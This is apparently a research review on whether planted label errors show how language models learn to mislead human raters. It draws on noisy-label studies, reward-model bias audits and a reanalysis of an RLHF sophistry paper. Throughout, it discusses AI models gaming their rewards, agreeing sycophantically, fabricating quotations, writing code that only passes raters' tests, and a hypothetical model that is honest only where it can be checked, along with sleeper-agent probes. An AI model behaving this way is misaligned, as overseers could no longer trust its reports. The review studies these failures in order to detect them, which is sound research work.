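Wentworth concluded from the dispute that in poorly understood fields, most experiments mainly measure something other than what the experimenter intended, and that people usually find out what was measured only by going through the details afterwards. In the noise study, much of the apparent robustness comes from counting only the network's top answer. With 100 random labels for each correct one, a network that had learned the label frequencies perfectly would give the correct digit a probability of about 11%. If it sampled its answers, it would be right about 11% of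 the time, and the study would have seemed to show extreme fragility. Wentworth therefore thought the experiment had little bearing on Yudkowsky's argument either way.

The image classifiers also had no influence over how often their raters erred, whereas a language model that trains on scores for its own answers can affect its rater's error rate. Suppose a rater wrongly accepts 1% of a model's answers, and these share a feature, such as a confident tone. Training rewards the feature, so the model produces it more often and the rater's error rate rises. This happened when models learned arithmetic from the checker that accepted any answer containing "python". A low error rate at the start of training is therefore less reassuring than the classifier results suggest.

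In the same exchange, Davis's optimist cited another reassuring result, which fails for a different reason. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained a language model to write summaries, with a penalty that kept it close to its original behaviour. As they weakened the penalty, the predicted quality of the summaries kept rising, but people's actual preference for them rose at first and then fell. The optimist thought this showed that researchers could see such problems and correct them. Wentworth replied that people's preferences were still the final measure, so the experiment couldn't reveal summaries that people liked by mistake. To detect those, researchers have to judge the model by something better than the labels used to train it.

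Planted errors pass this test, because the experimenter has the correct answers. But the set-up can also produce an alarming result. If an experimenter mislabels every program in a class, the error rate is far above the 50% at which the most common label becomes wrong. Any model that learns to predict the labels will then repeat the errors, and its blind-spot correlation will be high regardless of its other properties. The same applies to the language models that learned to follow misleading cues. Such results are poor evidence of how readily a model would mislead a rater who is right more than half the time.

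Reasoning like Wentworth's is risky because someone who looks for the real cause after seeing the data can usually find one that suits their theory. Turner guards against this by asking what each theory predicted beforehand, though Wentworth thought this approach misleading when the set-up, and not the theory, determines the outcome. An explanation found after the fact is more credible if it also makes a new prediction. Wentworth's predicts that raising the share of mislabelled 1s from 40% to 60% would destroy a network's accuracy on 1s, while adding far more random noise would not, given enough data.

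The two men disagreed less than the exchange suggests. Turner, who had also cited experiments in which strong models learned from weaker models' labels, later clarified that he denied only that rater errors are an obvious route to catastrophe. He still expected labelling mistakes to make some things go meaningfully wrong.

### The worst-case objection

A better experiment could address the objections so far. The Alignment Research Center's way of working leads to another objection that would apply to any finite set of experiments, however good.

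Christiano and colleagues develop ideas through a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a strategy for training a model to report what it knows, and the breaker looks for a counterexample, a case in which the strategy would work poorly. Holden Karnofsky, who was on the Center's board, explains in *AI alignment research links* that the researchers consider an idea to have failed if they can think of any way for it to fail. They do this, he says, because theorists in such a young field have few ways to find out whether an idea is any good, and could easily spend years on false progress. Rejecting ideas quickly gives them something definite to achieve each day.

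Christiano's essay *My research methodology* (2021) gives a deeper reason. Most techniques for preventing a model from strategically deceiving people depend on what neural networks happen to learn, how they generalise, and how this changes as they grow. Christiano wanted training methods that would work however those facts turned out, which he accepted was a much stricter standard than usual.

A planted-error test can't meet this standard. Suppose a builder proposes training a model with a new technique, planting errors in its labels, and trusting the model if it still answers truthfully. The breaker can describe a model that answers honestly whenever the experimenter is likely to have the correct answer, and otherwise answers with what a person would believe. This model passes the test however often it is repeated. The breaker only has to show that training could plausibly produce such a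 model, not that it probably would. The pessimist in Davis's dialogue makes a similar point about a con man who borrows $5 and pays it back. If he repaid the money only to be trusted with more, his honesty over $5 is no evidence that he would repay a larger sum.

A statistical bound from test questions can't rule out false reports on questions that the model treats differently. If a model gives no false reports on 300 independent test questions, an experimenter can be about 95% confident that its true rate is below 1%, because a model with a 1% rate would give no false reports on all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That bound applies only to questions drawn in the same way as the test questions.

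The objection is weaker against bad results, since one clear failure is a counterexample. A worst-case theorist can therefore use experiments to reject strategies without accepting that they can show a strategy works.

### The empiricist's reply

Empiricists answer that the standard is too strict to guide decisions. The Alignment Research Center itself wrote, in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, that it could describe situations in which every strategy it had thought of would fail, and that these situations "may or may not come up in practice". Karnofsky also thought it unclear how much the problem would matter, though he worried that a model could pass many tests by answering as a human judge would. Developers training models today have to choose between methods that all fail in the worst case. A test that shows one method resisting a given kind of error better than another helps them choose,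 even if it doesn't show that either method is reliable.

Arguments about what could happen also have a poor record in machine learning. Davis's optimist cites a network that learns clock arithmetic, in which 7 + 8 makes 3 on a twelve-hour clock. The network is trained on only some of the possible sums, but it learns a method that also works on the rest. Someone counting the functions that fit the training sums would have expected it to fail on new ones, because far more of those functions get the other sums wrong than get them all right. The optimist concludes that experiments in the wrong setting and thought experiments with the wrong assumptions can both mislead, and that it isn't obvious which to trust when they conflict.

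The pessimist replies that arithmetic has a single consistent solution, while messier tasks don't. The labels in the example were also all correct. When a rater's errors follow a simple rule, the consistent solution may include those errors, so a network that finds it easily could make the problem worse. The example is good evidence against assuming that training will fail, but weak evidence that training on biased labels will produce honest reports.

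Experiments can also affect the worst-case argument itself, because the breaker's story has to be plausible, and evidence about how models learn can make it less so. A commenter on the dialogue complained that people argued over which way the evidence should shift beliefs without saying by how much. Some made-up numbers show why this matters.

Suppose an experimenter thinks there is a 40% chance that a model is an honest reporter, a 40% chance that it is an ordinary human simulator, and a 20% chance that it is honest only where someone can check. The honest reporter and the selectively honest model would each pass a planted-error test 95% of the time, while the simulator would pass 5% of the time.

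| Kind of model | Before the test | After the model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reporter | 40% | 64% |
| Ordinary human simulator | 40% | 3% |
| Honest only where someone can check | 20% | 32% |

The test has almost ruled out the ordinary simulator, which is a substantial gain, but it has also made the selectively honest model more likely. Since that model and the honest reporter pass equally often, repeating the test never changes the two-to-one odds between them.

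## Whether planted errors resemble the errors raters really make

Any conclusion about real raters depends on how closely planted errors resemble natural ones. The two can differ in at least five ways, some of which would make the blind-spot correlation too high and others too low.

### Five ways the errors can differ

Survey researchers have long had to deal with unreliable answers, and Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, apply their methods to labelling. They split a rater's error into three parts:

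error = βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here βⱼ comes from the item j, such as an ambiguous sentence that misleads most people. The term ρᵢ is a lasting tendency of rater i, who may lack medical training. The term σᵢⱼₜ varies from one occasion t to the next, because people get tired or distracted. Chew and colleagues found evidence of all three in a dataset where several people judged whether one sentence follows from another. The planted rule about programs that fail only on empty input imitates only βⱼ, since every rater makes the error on every occasion.

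Natural errors usually depend on the individual item. *Understanding Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels* (Jiang and Yang, 2020) gives the example of two Honda models that are easier to confuse in photographs taken from the side. A network can learn to repeat errors confined to side views, as with the 1s relabelled as 7s, but is largely unaffected by the same small number scattered at random across the class. Random flips therefore make the correlation too low, while mislabelling a whole class makes it too high because no correct label in the class contradicts the error.

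Planted errors also tend to follow simple rules, which models learn more readily than complicated ones. A real rater's mistakes may depend on a combination of an answer's length, tone and subject, which takes more examples or a more capable model to learn. If so, a simple planted rule would make the correlation too high, especially in weaker models.

Natural errors also tend to fall on hard questions, where models struggle too, so a model's errors will correlate somewhat with the raters' even if it never misreports. Planting errors on easy questions avoids this problem, but a model that is sure of an answer may need more wrong labels to abandon it than one that only leans towards it. A test on easy questions could therefore underestimate how often the model misreports.

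Raters also differ. Suppose 40% of raters share a blind spot for one class of questions, and one rater labels each question. Then 40% of the labels in that class are wrong, and a model that gives the most common label still answers correctly. If developers take a majority vote of three raters, the share of wrong labels falls to 35%. But if 60% of raters have the blind spot, the vote raises the share from 60% to 65%. A planted error that affects every label in the class leaves out these differences between raters, so it makes the correlation between errors too high.

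But raters who contradict each other can still share a bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses raters who favour answers that agree with the views in the prompt. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training on raters' preferences.) If the prompts take both sides of an issue, these raters' errors seem to cancel out, but a reward model can still learn that agreement is good. A rater's errors may also change over time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether working conditions systematically shift a rater's labels. If they do, a list of that rater's blind spots would soon be out of date.

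Finally, a model may know about some errors before it sees any labels, because text written by and about people contains plenty of evidence that they like flattery and hold certain misconceptions. But it has to learn an arbitrary planted error, such as accepting sums whose first digit is one too high, from the labels alone, which should make the correlation too low when there are few labels. Researchers have also found that models imitate errors more when the errors are easy to simulate. Anthropic's recipe compensates by describing the errors in a system prompt, but this may give the model more information than it would have about real raters, and so make the correlation too high.

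### Two experiments on image classifiers

The first direct comparisons of planted errors with raters' real errors used image classifiers. These experiments are dated, because the networks were small and had no information about who had labelled the pictures. They were carefully controlled, but their results seem to contradict each other.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, creating CIFAR-10N. Three workers labelled each image, and about 18% of their labels were wrong. A majority vote reduced this to 9%. The researchers also made a "worst" set, which used a wrong label whenever any of the three workers had given one, and 40% of its labels were wrong. They created CIFAR-100N from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Each image got one worker's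 label, and 40% of these labels were wrong.

For comparison, the researchers made synthetic labels that confused the same classes equally often. If workers labeled 13% of trucks as automobiles, the researchers also mislabeled 13% of trucks that way, but chose the trucks at random. Any difference between the two sets had to come from which images the workers got wrong. To check that the workers' errors did depend on the image, the researchers sorted each class into five groups of similar pictures and compared the errors across groups. The pattern of the workers' errors differed from the synthetic one far more than chance would explain (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻³⁶).

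They then trained networks on each kind of label and tested them on correctly labelled images. The table gives the accuracy after training on synthetic labels minus the accuracy after training on human ones, in percentage points. All the methods except standard training are designed to resist wrong labels.

| Training method | CIFAR-10N, one worker's label | CIFAR-10N, "worst" set | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|
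| Standard | 4.50 to 6.01 | 9.00 | 1.20 |
| Forward correction | 4.27 to 4.86 | 7.08 | −0.14 |
| Co-teaching+ | 0.86 to 1.05 | 2.63 | −0.61 |
| ELR | −0.97 to −0.51 | −1.64 | 1.05 |

With standard training, human errors did more harm than synthetic ones, and the gap was widest where errors were most common. The networks also assigned high confidence to the workers' wrong labels more readily than to the synthetic ones. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the workers' tendency to err on misleading images. But the difference in harm nearly disappeared on CIFAR-100N, where five of the eleven methods did slightly better with human labels. Some of the "errors" in that dataset were debatable. For example, the official label for a photograph of a man holding a flatfish is "flatfish", but workers tended to label such pictures "man".

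Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, found the opposite. They searched the web for images of each class in two collections, one of everyday objects and animals and one of 196 kinds of car. Three to five people checked whether each image matched its search term. The researchers then replaced up to 80% of the correct training images with web images that didn't match, but kept the labels. For comparison, they made sets with the same share of wrong labels by giving random wrong labels to the original images.

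Jiang and Yang report that when 60% of the car labels were wrong, a network trained on the web errors classified 66% of test images correctly, while one trained on random errors classified only 9% correctly. Networks trained from scratch on cars reached a best accuracy of 77.7% with web errors and 53.8% with random ones, averaged over all noise levels. But the web errors were harder to correct. At 50% noise on the other collection, the researchers' own remedy raised the best accuracy by 16.3% with random errors but only 2.4% with web errors.

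Jiang and colleagues suggest that web errors did less harm because the wrong images resembled the right ones. Another possible reason is how they built the sets. A web search for "ladybug" might return a fly, but learning to call flies ladybugs doesn't lower a network's score on a test without flies. Many web errors were like this, with images from outside the list of classes. A random flip, by contrast, mislabels the kind of picture that will appear in the test. So does a worker who calls a truck an automobile, because the test includes both.

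The two teams also used different planted errors as their baseline. Wei and colleagues kept the workers' rates of confusion between classes and randomised only which images were mislabelled, while Jiang and colleagues made every wrong class equally likely. The first experiment therefore measured the effect of errors that depend on the image, and the second combined this effect with those of a different source of errors, different pictures and different rates of confusion between classes.

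No single correction factor could convert results from planted errors into results for natural ones, because even the sign of the difference depends on the baseline, the dataset and the training method. Within CIFAR-10N alone, the difference ranged from 9 points in one direction to 1.6 points in the other. Neither experiment measured the blind-spot correlation. Lower accuracy may mean that a network copied its raters' errors, or only that it learned less.

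An experiment with text had the same limitation. In *NoisywikiHow*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2023) sorted steps from how-to articles into 158 categories and planted errors in the hardest cases, where the wrong text closely resembled the right text. Like Jiang and colleagues, they replaced the item, kept the label and measured accuracy. The accuracy of the language model BERT fell from 60% with correct labels to 48% when 60% of the labels were wrong.

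### Comparisons with language models

For language models, the closest equivalent to CIFAR-N is TRIVIA+, a dataset that Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*. It contains 3,224 answers that language models gave to questions about a supplied text. Up to six annotators judged whether each answer was faithful to the text, and a majority vote settled disagreements. The task was hard, and individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time.

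The researchers then corrupted 15% of the final labels in several ways. Two methods used the annotators' real disagreements. One adopted the verdicts of particular annotators who had dissented from the majority, and the other picked dissenting verdicts at random. Another method flipped labels at random. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on each set of labels to detect unfaithful answers.

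| Training labels | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.663 | 72.7% |
| Verdicts of dissenting annotators | 0.638 | 69.8% |
| Dissenting verdicts picked at random | 0.632 | 68.4% |
| Random flips | 0.631 | 73.2% |

All three kinds of error did about equal harm to F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, but real disagreements seemed to do more harm to accuracy. Chen and colleagues report no significant difference among the three, although their introduction singles out errors that depend on the item as a significant problem. With one modest model and an error rate of 15%, the experiment provides little support for the view that human errors are harder to learn from.

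A difference did appear when the researchers put the errors in the test labels. A language model judged the answers from fixed instructions, without training on the annotators' labels. It agreed with 74.9% of the labels when all were correct, 72.4% when some were replaced with dissenting annotators' verdicts, and 66.4% when some were flipped at random. If exactly 15% of the labels were wrong in each case, these figures imply that the model erred on about 42% of the answers the dissenters had mislabelled and 22% of the rest. With random flips, it erred on about 22% of the answers with flipped labels and 26% of the rest.

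The judge's errors therefore overlapped with the annotators' errors even though it was never given their labels. Chen and colleagues suggest that annotators disagree on borderline cases, where automatic judges also go wrong. A knowledge check has to remove this correlation between errors and difficulty, and randomly planted errors don't reproduce it.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly raters hold their preferences. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from an AI system and chose the better one. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the rejected answer on the next page, told them they had selected it, and asked them to explain why. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet.

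Psychologists call this choice blindness. The 91% suggests that many preferences are so weak that people will defend the opposite one. It isn't an error rate for labels, because ordinary labelling sites don't swap anyone's answers. The participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. If many labels are close to arbitrary, a planted error that every rater makes firmly and repeatedly is a poor model of those labels.

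In a separate experiment, Wu planted errors in 160,800 pairs from a public dataset of human preferences by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. Reward models trained on these pairs normally give the preferred answer a higher score, and the average difference is called the margin. Swapping 16.3% of the pairs halved the margin of a model with 86 million parameters, and swapping 32.6% halved that of a model with 2 billion. Accuracy fell little at first, dropping only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the pairs were swapped.

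The choice of pairs mattered as much as their number. When Wu swapped a random 30% of the pairs, the smaller model reversed about 20% of the preferences of a model trained on the original labels. Swapping the 30% with the largest margins reversed 23%, and swapping the 30% with the smallest margins reversed 40%, almost as many as swapping a random half of all pairs (44%). If raters make most of their mistakes on pairs with small margins, planting errors at random greatly understates the harm.

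Wu's experiment also shows that random errors in labels can become systematic errors in scores. With half the pairs swapped, the labels contained no information about which answer was better, yet the reward model tended to score longer answers higher (the rank correlation was 0.39). Training a language model on those scores would favour longer answers, although nobody had planted a bias towards length.

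### Natural biases in reward models

Researchers have also begun to look for natural errors in the reward models that developers use. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) studied Skywork-V2-8B, which led a public ranking of reward models at the time. One language model suggested features that might raise an answer's score, and others rewrote answers to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible. A feature counted as a bias if the reward model preferred answers with it and a stronger language model preferred answers without it.

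This search produced 17 candidates, and 10 of them passed a statistical test on new prompts. When users asked for opinions on politics, the reward model gave higher scores to answers with triple spaces between words. When they asked about events that had never happened, it gave higher scores to answers with invented details, such as a quotation from a named official. This fits a study with human raters, in which training made models' answers more convincing but not more accurate. The method would miss any flaw that the reward model shared with the stronger model, so the reward model probably has other biases too.

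To find out how much the search missed, Wang and colleagues planted three biases, towards answers that open with a word like "Sure", contain section headings, or contain lists. A simple text search can detect each of these. The first step of the method often identified them, provided that some but not all of the sampled answers had the feature. This is some evidence that the method finds obvious biases, but little evidence that it finds ones like the triple spaces, which appeared on some topics and not on others.

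*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) tested five reward models for known biases. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it included an expression of doubt. In 24% to 63% of cases, they also favoured a wrong answer that the user had suggested, even though the researchers used only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them, apparently because their developers had overcorrected.

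These natural biases differ in important ways from the planted errors they most resemble.

| Planted error | Closest natural bias | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A checker accepts any output containing "Certainly" | Higher scores for triple spaces between words | The natural bias depends on the topic |
| Training rewards a model for following a cue that always points to a wrong answer | Higher scores for an answer that the user suggested | Users are often right, so agreeing is often correct |
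| A checker accepts numbers that are slightly off in one direction | Higher or lower scores for long answers | The direction varies between reward models |

The second row matters most for the blind-spot correlation. A model that follows a cue that is always wrong gives a false answer every time it does so, while a model that has learned to agree with users also gives many correct answers by agreeing. An experimenter who planted errors only where the user is wrong would therefore get a clearer correlation than the natural bias produces.

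Fein and colleagues also found that a bias that is easy to describe can be hard to remove. They looked for a direction in each reward model's activations that corresponded to a bias and subtracted it. This reduced the biases involving length, doubt and the position of an answer. It didn't work for agreement with the user, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or had other drawbacks. "Agrees with the user" is as short a description as "prefers long answers", but the reward model's representation of it overlaps with useful information. Planted errors that are both easy to describe and represented separately from useful information could therefore make a remedy look better than it is.

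### Copying the errors people make

Defenders of planted errors can answer most of these objections by planting more realistic errors. An experimenter can measure the mistakes people make and copy them into a correctly labelled dataset, instead of inventing a rule, and still control how many there are. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) did this by reusing annotators' dissenting labels, the method later adopted for TRIVIA+. The resulting errors had similar properties to real mistakes checked by hand, and were harder to detect than synthetic errors.

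Yue and Vance's experiment with the former-state capitals is close to this ideal, because they planted mistaken verdicts that a language-model judge had actually made. This kept the natural content of the errors, and they still had a control group. Copying real verdicts also preserves whatever the model learned about such errors in pretraining, which an invented rule can't do.

Reusing verdicts requires several labels for every item, so other researchers have tried to synthesise human-like errors. In *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021) used models to produce imperfect labels, whose distribution resembled that of human labels more closely than random flips did. This is progress, but random flips are a low standard for comparison.

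Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, went further and tried to identify what makes human errors hard to resist. They began with the labels in CIFAR-10N and a standard measure of whether a network has memorised a label y for an image x:

mem = P(network predicts y | x was in training) − P(network predicts y | x was left out).

A high value means that the network gives the label only if it has seen that example. A low value can mean either that the network never learns the label or that it would give the label anyway because it has learned a pattern from other images. To tell these apart, the researchers trained 1,500 networks, each without a random 30% of a chosen set of examples, and plotted the two probabilities separately. Both probabilities were high for more of the human errors than of the synthetic ones. Networks thus reproduced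 some of the workers' mistakes on images they had never seen, which is also what a planted-error test with new questions is meant to detect.

Many of these errors formed tight clusters of similar pictures. One cluster consisted of deer, some of which looked more like moose, that workers had often labelled as horses. Lim and colleagues imitate this with "cluster-based noise". They arrange the images by similarity, place several points at random among those of each class, and relabel every image within a certain distance of a point as the nearest other class.

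Lim and colleagues compared this with an earlier method that puts errors where a network finds it hardest to separate two classes. In CIFAR-10, cluster-based noise lowered accuracy by a further 4.5 to 9.0 percentage points when 35% of labels were wrong, and by 13.9 to 30.1 points at the higher noise level. It is clearly a harder test, but this doesn't show that it is closer to human error, because they compared it with another synthetic method and not with the workers' own labels, and at noise levels well above the workers' 18%. The method also copies the shape of human errors but not their location. Since the points are random, it may mislabel a cluster of deer that no person would mistake for horses. Being able to predict human mistakes would not help a language model with errors placed this way.

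Even an experimenter who copies real errors exactly can copy only those that somebody has identified. In TRIVIA+, an annotator's mistake appears as a disagreement with the majority, so a mistake that most annotators share is recorded as correct. Dissenting labels therefore under-represent the annotators' most consistent mistakes, which a model would learn most easily and gain the most by exploiting. CIFAR-10N avoids this problem because its correct labels don't come from the workers, but few important tasks have an independent answer key.

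Faithful copies of raters' errors also bring back the honest mistakes that come with hard questions. A control copy can remove much of this effect, but few misreports are left to count when the model knows few of the answers in the corrupted class.

A fixed set of copied verdicts also doesn't change as the model changes. Real raters judge whatever the model writes, including kinds of answer that didn't exist when researchers measured the raters' errors. If training leads the model to write more persuasively, raters may begin to make mistakes that are not in the copied set. Researchers can observe those mistakes only if raters are still judging while the model learns.

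## Whether unplanted errors give better evidence

If planted errors differ from natural ones, the obvious remedy is to study models trained on mistakes people really make. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They criticised earlier studies for making models misleading on purpose, through special prompts, training data or rewards, and then assuming that the conclusions would hold for ordinary training. They called this deliberately produced behaviour "intended sophistry" and looked for unintended sophistry that standard methods produce.

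### Two tasks and three rewards

Both tasks have an answer key, so the researchers could tell when people had accepted a wrong answer. In the reading task, from a collection called QuALITY, a model gets a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and must choose one of two possible answers and argue for it. Several readers without a time limit had determined the right answers. In the programming task, from a collection called APPS, the model writes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes every test supplied with the problem. Each problem has 34 tests on average.

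Asking people to judge every answer during training would cost too much, so developers usually train on an automatic substitute. Wen and colleagues used three. For reading, they trained one reward model on people's judgements of answers and arguments in the same kind of task, and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own questions. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a third reward model, so they watched how people check code. Because people wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the collection. This rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with people's, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

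After model training, 35 experienced readers judged the reading answers, with the passage in front of them and three minutes for each answer. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. None of the judges knew whether an answer came from before or after training, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

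| Reward used in training | Change in approval of all answers | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The paper's abstract reports increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the share of wrong answers that people accepted. These are percentage points, and the relative increases are both about 60%. The models' correctness barely changed. The figures for wrong answers come only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in difficulty don't distort the comparison. After training with the task-specific reward, people misjudged 58.5% of all the reading answers, which is worse than the 50% expected from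 random guessing.

The trained reading models produced more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests people tended to write. In one case, its program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the program written before training passed 58.3%. The trained model's program still misled the evaluator because it passed every test the evaluator thought of.

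Wen and colleagues also trained control models on true correctness. These gave more correct answers, and people's acceptance of their wrong answers rose much less. For programming, this is good evidence that errors in the original reward contributed to the larger rise. For reading, the correct reward depended only on the chosen answer, so training did nothing to improve the arguments, and people often marked themselves unsure. The reading comparison therefore can't separate the effect of removing the reward's errors from the effect of removing any reward for arguing well.

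### A probe that worked on planted deception

The most important result for planted errors concerns a probe that Anthropic had tested on "sleeper agents", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave when a trigger appears. One wrote secure code if the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws if it was 2024.

To build this very simple probe, the researchers recorded the model's activations on two short texts in which an assistant answers whether it is a helpful AI, with "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They took the difference between the two sets of activations as a direction, and scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along it. Given one prompt that would set off the bad behaviour and one that wouldn't, the probe scored the first higher 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

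Wen and colleagues applied a similar probe to the responses of a model they had trained. They replaced the single direction with a small neural network and tried many settings, but even the best version did little better than chance. They concluded that unintended sophistry can be inherently different from the planted kind, and that a detector for one may not work on the other. If so, a method that performs well on planted errors could fail on the cases it was built to detect.

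### What the models could see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) originally planned to extend this work. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they reran the reading experiment with the general reward model and again found that reward rose during training while true accuracy fell slightly. But the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model supplied with the original code already chose B for 88.5% of questions.

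They found a likely reason in the code, which cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, although the model could have taken 4,096. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the questions. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story. The trained model therefore usually had no way to find the right answer, and the reward model had no way to recognise it, though training could still make the arguments sound better.

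Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story. This required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased, whereas in the original study it had ended at about 50%.

To separate the effect of the missing text from that of the other changes, they removed the text again but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the text clearly mattered a great deal. But there was no "reward hacking", which they define as accuracy falling while the reward rises. They write that the reward hacking in the original experiment was entirely due to the missing text. Their own run contradicts this, since removing the text didn't bring the reward hacking back, so the older model or its prompts must have contributed. Their definition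 is also narrow, because a model that earns more reward while its accuracy stays near chance is also learning to score well without being right.

The re-examination left out much of the original study:

- It didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would accept more wrong answers from the repaired model.
- It didn't retrain a model with the task-specific reward model, although that reward model also lacked the story.
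- It didn't rerun the programming training. There the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to check.

Chandna and colleagues had a small computing budget, and each repaired run took eight large processors about three days. Because most programming problems reached the model in full, the programming result is now the stronger part of the original evidence. The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. They dispute only how much this study shows about standard training on annotators' judgements.

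### The reply on realism and intention

The version that Chandna and colleagues posted on LessWrong in December 2025 includes a reply from the original authors, who defend the missing text as realistic. They argue that people who are short of time can't check a long source either, and that earlier experiments also kept the full text from the judges. Common training software shortens texts too, and many companies can't afford to train on long ones. The authors say that they built flaws into the reward but didn't intend the resulting deception of people. They never prompted the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They add that intention is a matter of degree.

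The study's figures give some support to the argument about realism. Even before training, people who had the whole passage and three minutes misjudged 41% to 43% of the reading answers, so a reward model that has never seen the story is not very different from such a reader. But even a slight tendency to favour right answers can steer training towards them, as the experiments with random labels showed, and a reward model without the story may have no such tendency. The critics also point out that judges in the earlier experiments had other help, such as a tool that checked quotations against the text, so a debater couldn't make them up. And the argument about hurried raters can't justify hiding most of the story from the model in training, because a rater's lack of time doesn't prevent a model from reading it.

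The reply about intention weakens the study's main claim. If the flaws were part of the design, they were planted errors, and the study belongs with the ones it criticised. The paper had described its training as "standard, innocuous practices" and contrasted it with a study that used deliberately flawed rewards. The critics are nearly right that the paper never mentions the missing text. An appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the inputs of the model in training, which did see part of it, so a reader could hardly have guessed what was missing.

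The study does include some natural errors, made by the people who judged the final answers. These people had no part in the training, and more of them accepted wrong answers from the trained models. But ordinary training might not have produced models like these.

### Errors planted by accident

If the critics are right, the researchers planted errors without noticing. A line of code that shortens a text can have the same effect as a corrupted label, because it makes the reward wrong in a predictable way. But researchers who plant errors by accident lose the advantage of knowing where the errors are, and the errors still aren't natural.

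Researchers who describe errors as natural therefore need to show that they are, and some of the checks take little work. They can print exactly what the model and the rater receive, test whether the reward model prefers right answers more often than chance, and count how often the model answers with each letter. In this case, the letter counts were enough to start the investigation.

The researchers wrote the programming reward's two-test rule themselves, so its errors are planted. But they modelled the rule on how people check programs, and it agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with each other. The general reward model for reading was trained on real human preferences, but it scored answers about stories without access to the stories. The planted rule was probably the better imitation of a human rater. Human labels don't make a reward model's errors natural if the model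 lacks information that a real rater would have.

The missing text also means that most of the reading errors fail the knowledge check and don't count as misreports. If the model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong, and the shortened story has enough information to answer only 13 of the 100, then at least 37 of the wrong answers are guesses. At most about a quarter of the wrong answers could then be misreports, assuming the researchers shortened the stories in the same way when they tested the model. The reading result mostly shows that training made guesses more convincing.

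A model that supports its guess with an invented quotation may have the information to tell that the quotation isn't in the text it received. If so, the quotation would misreport the model's evidence even if its answer was an honest guess, but nobody tested for this. Nobody checked whether the programming model knew that its programs were wrong, either. A model can learn to write code that handles simple cases without representing that the code fails on harder ones.

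*Machine Bullshit* (2025) separates ignorance from misreporting more directly. It reports how often a model made explicitly positive claims about a feature when the truth was unknown and when it was negative. After RLHF training, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5% in the first case and from 11.8% to 67.9% in the second. If the model had access to the negative information, ignorance can't explain the second increase.

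A better version of the reading experiment would give the model the whole story and train the reward model on the verdicts of people who had three minutes to read it. Chandna and colleagues always removed or restored the text for both models together, so their runs can't show which omission mattered more. Their repaired reward model could also read the entire story, which a hurried person can't, so the rise to 72% may overstate the gain to expect with real raters. If a fully informed model still argued for wrong answers to satisfy a hurried rater, its errors would be much better candidates for misreports.

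### How much of the probe result survives

The probe's failure is also harder to interpret than it first appeared. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a detector can be expected to catch only falsehoods that the model knows to be false. For example, if a model gives a wrong answer about an event that happened after its training data ends, its activations may contain no sign of a lie. On the reading task, even a perfect detector of known falsehoods might therefore have scored near chance at separating right from wrong answers. The objection is weaker for the programs, which Wen and colleagues mention when they describe the probe, but without a knowledge check it still applies. Mallen and colleagues avoided this problem because their models gave the right answers in another context.

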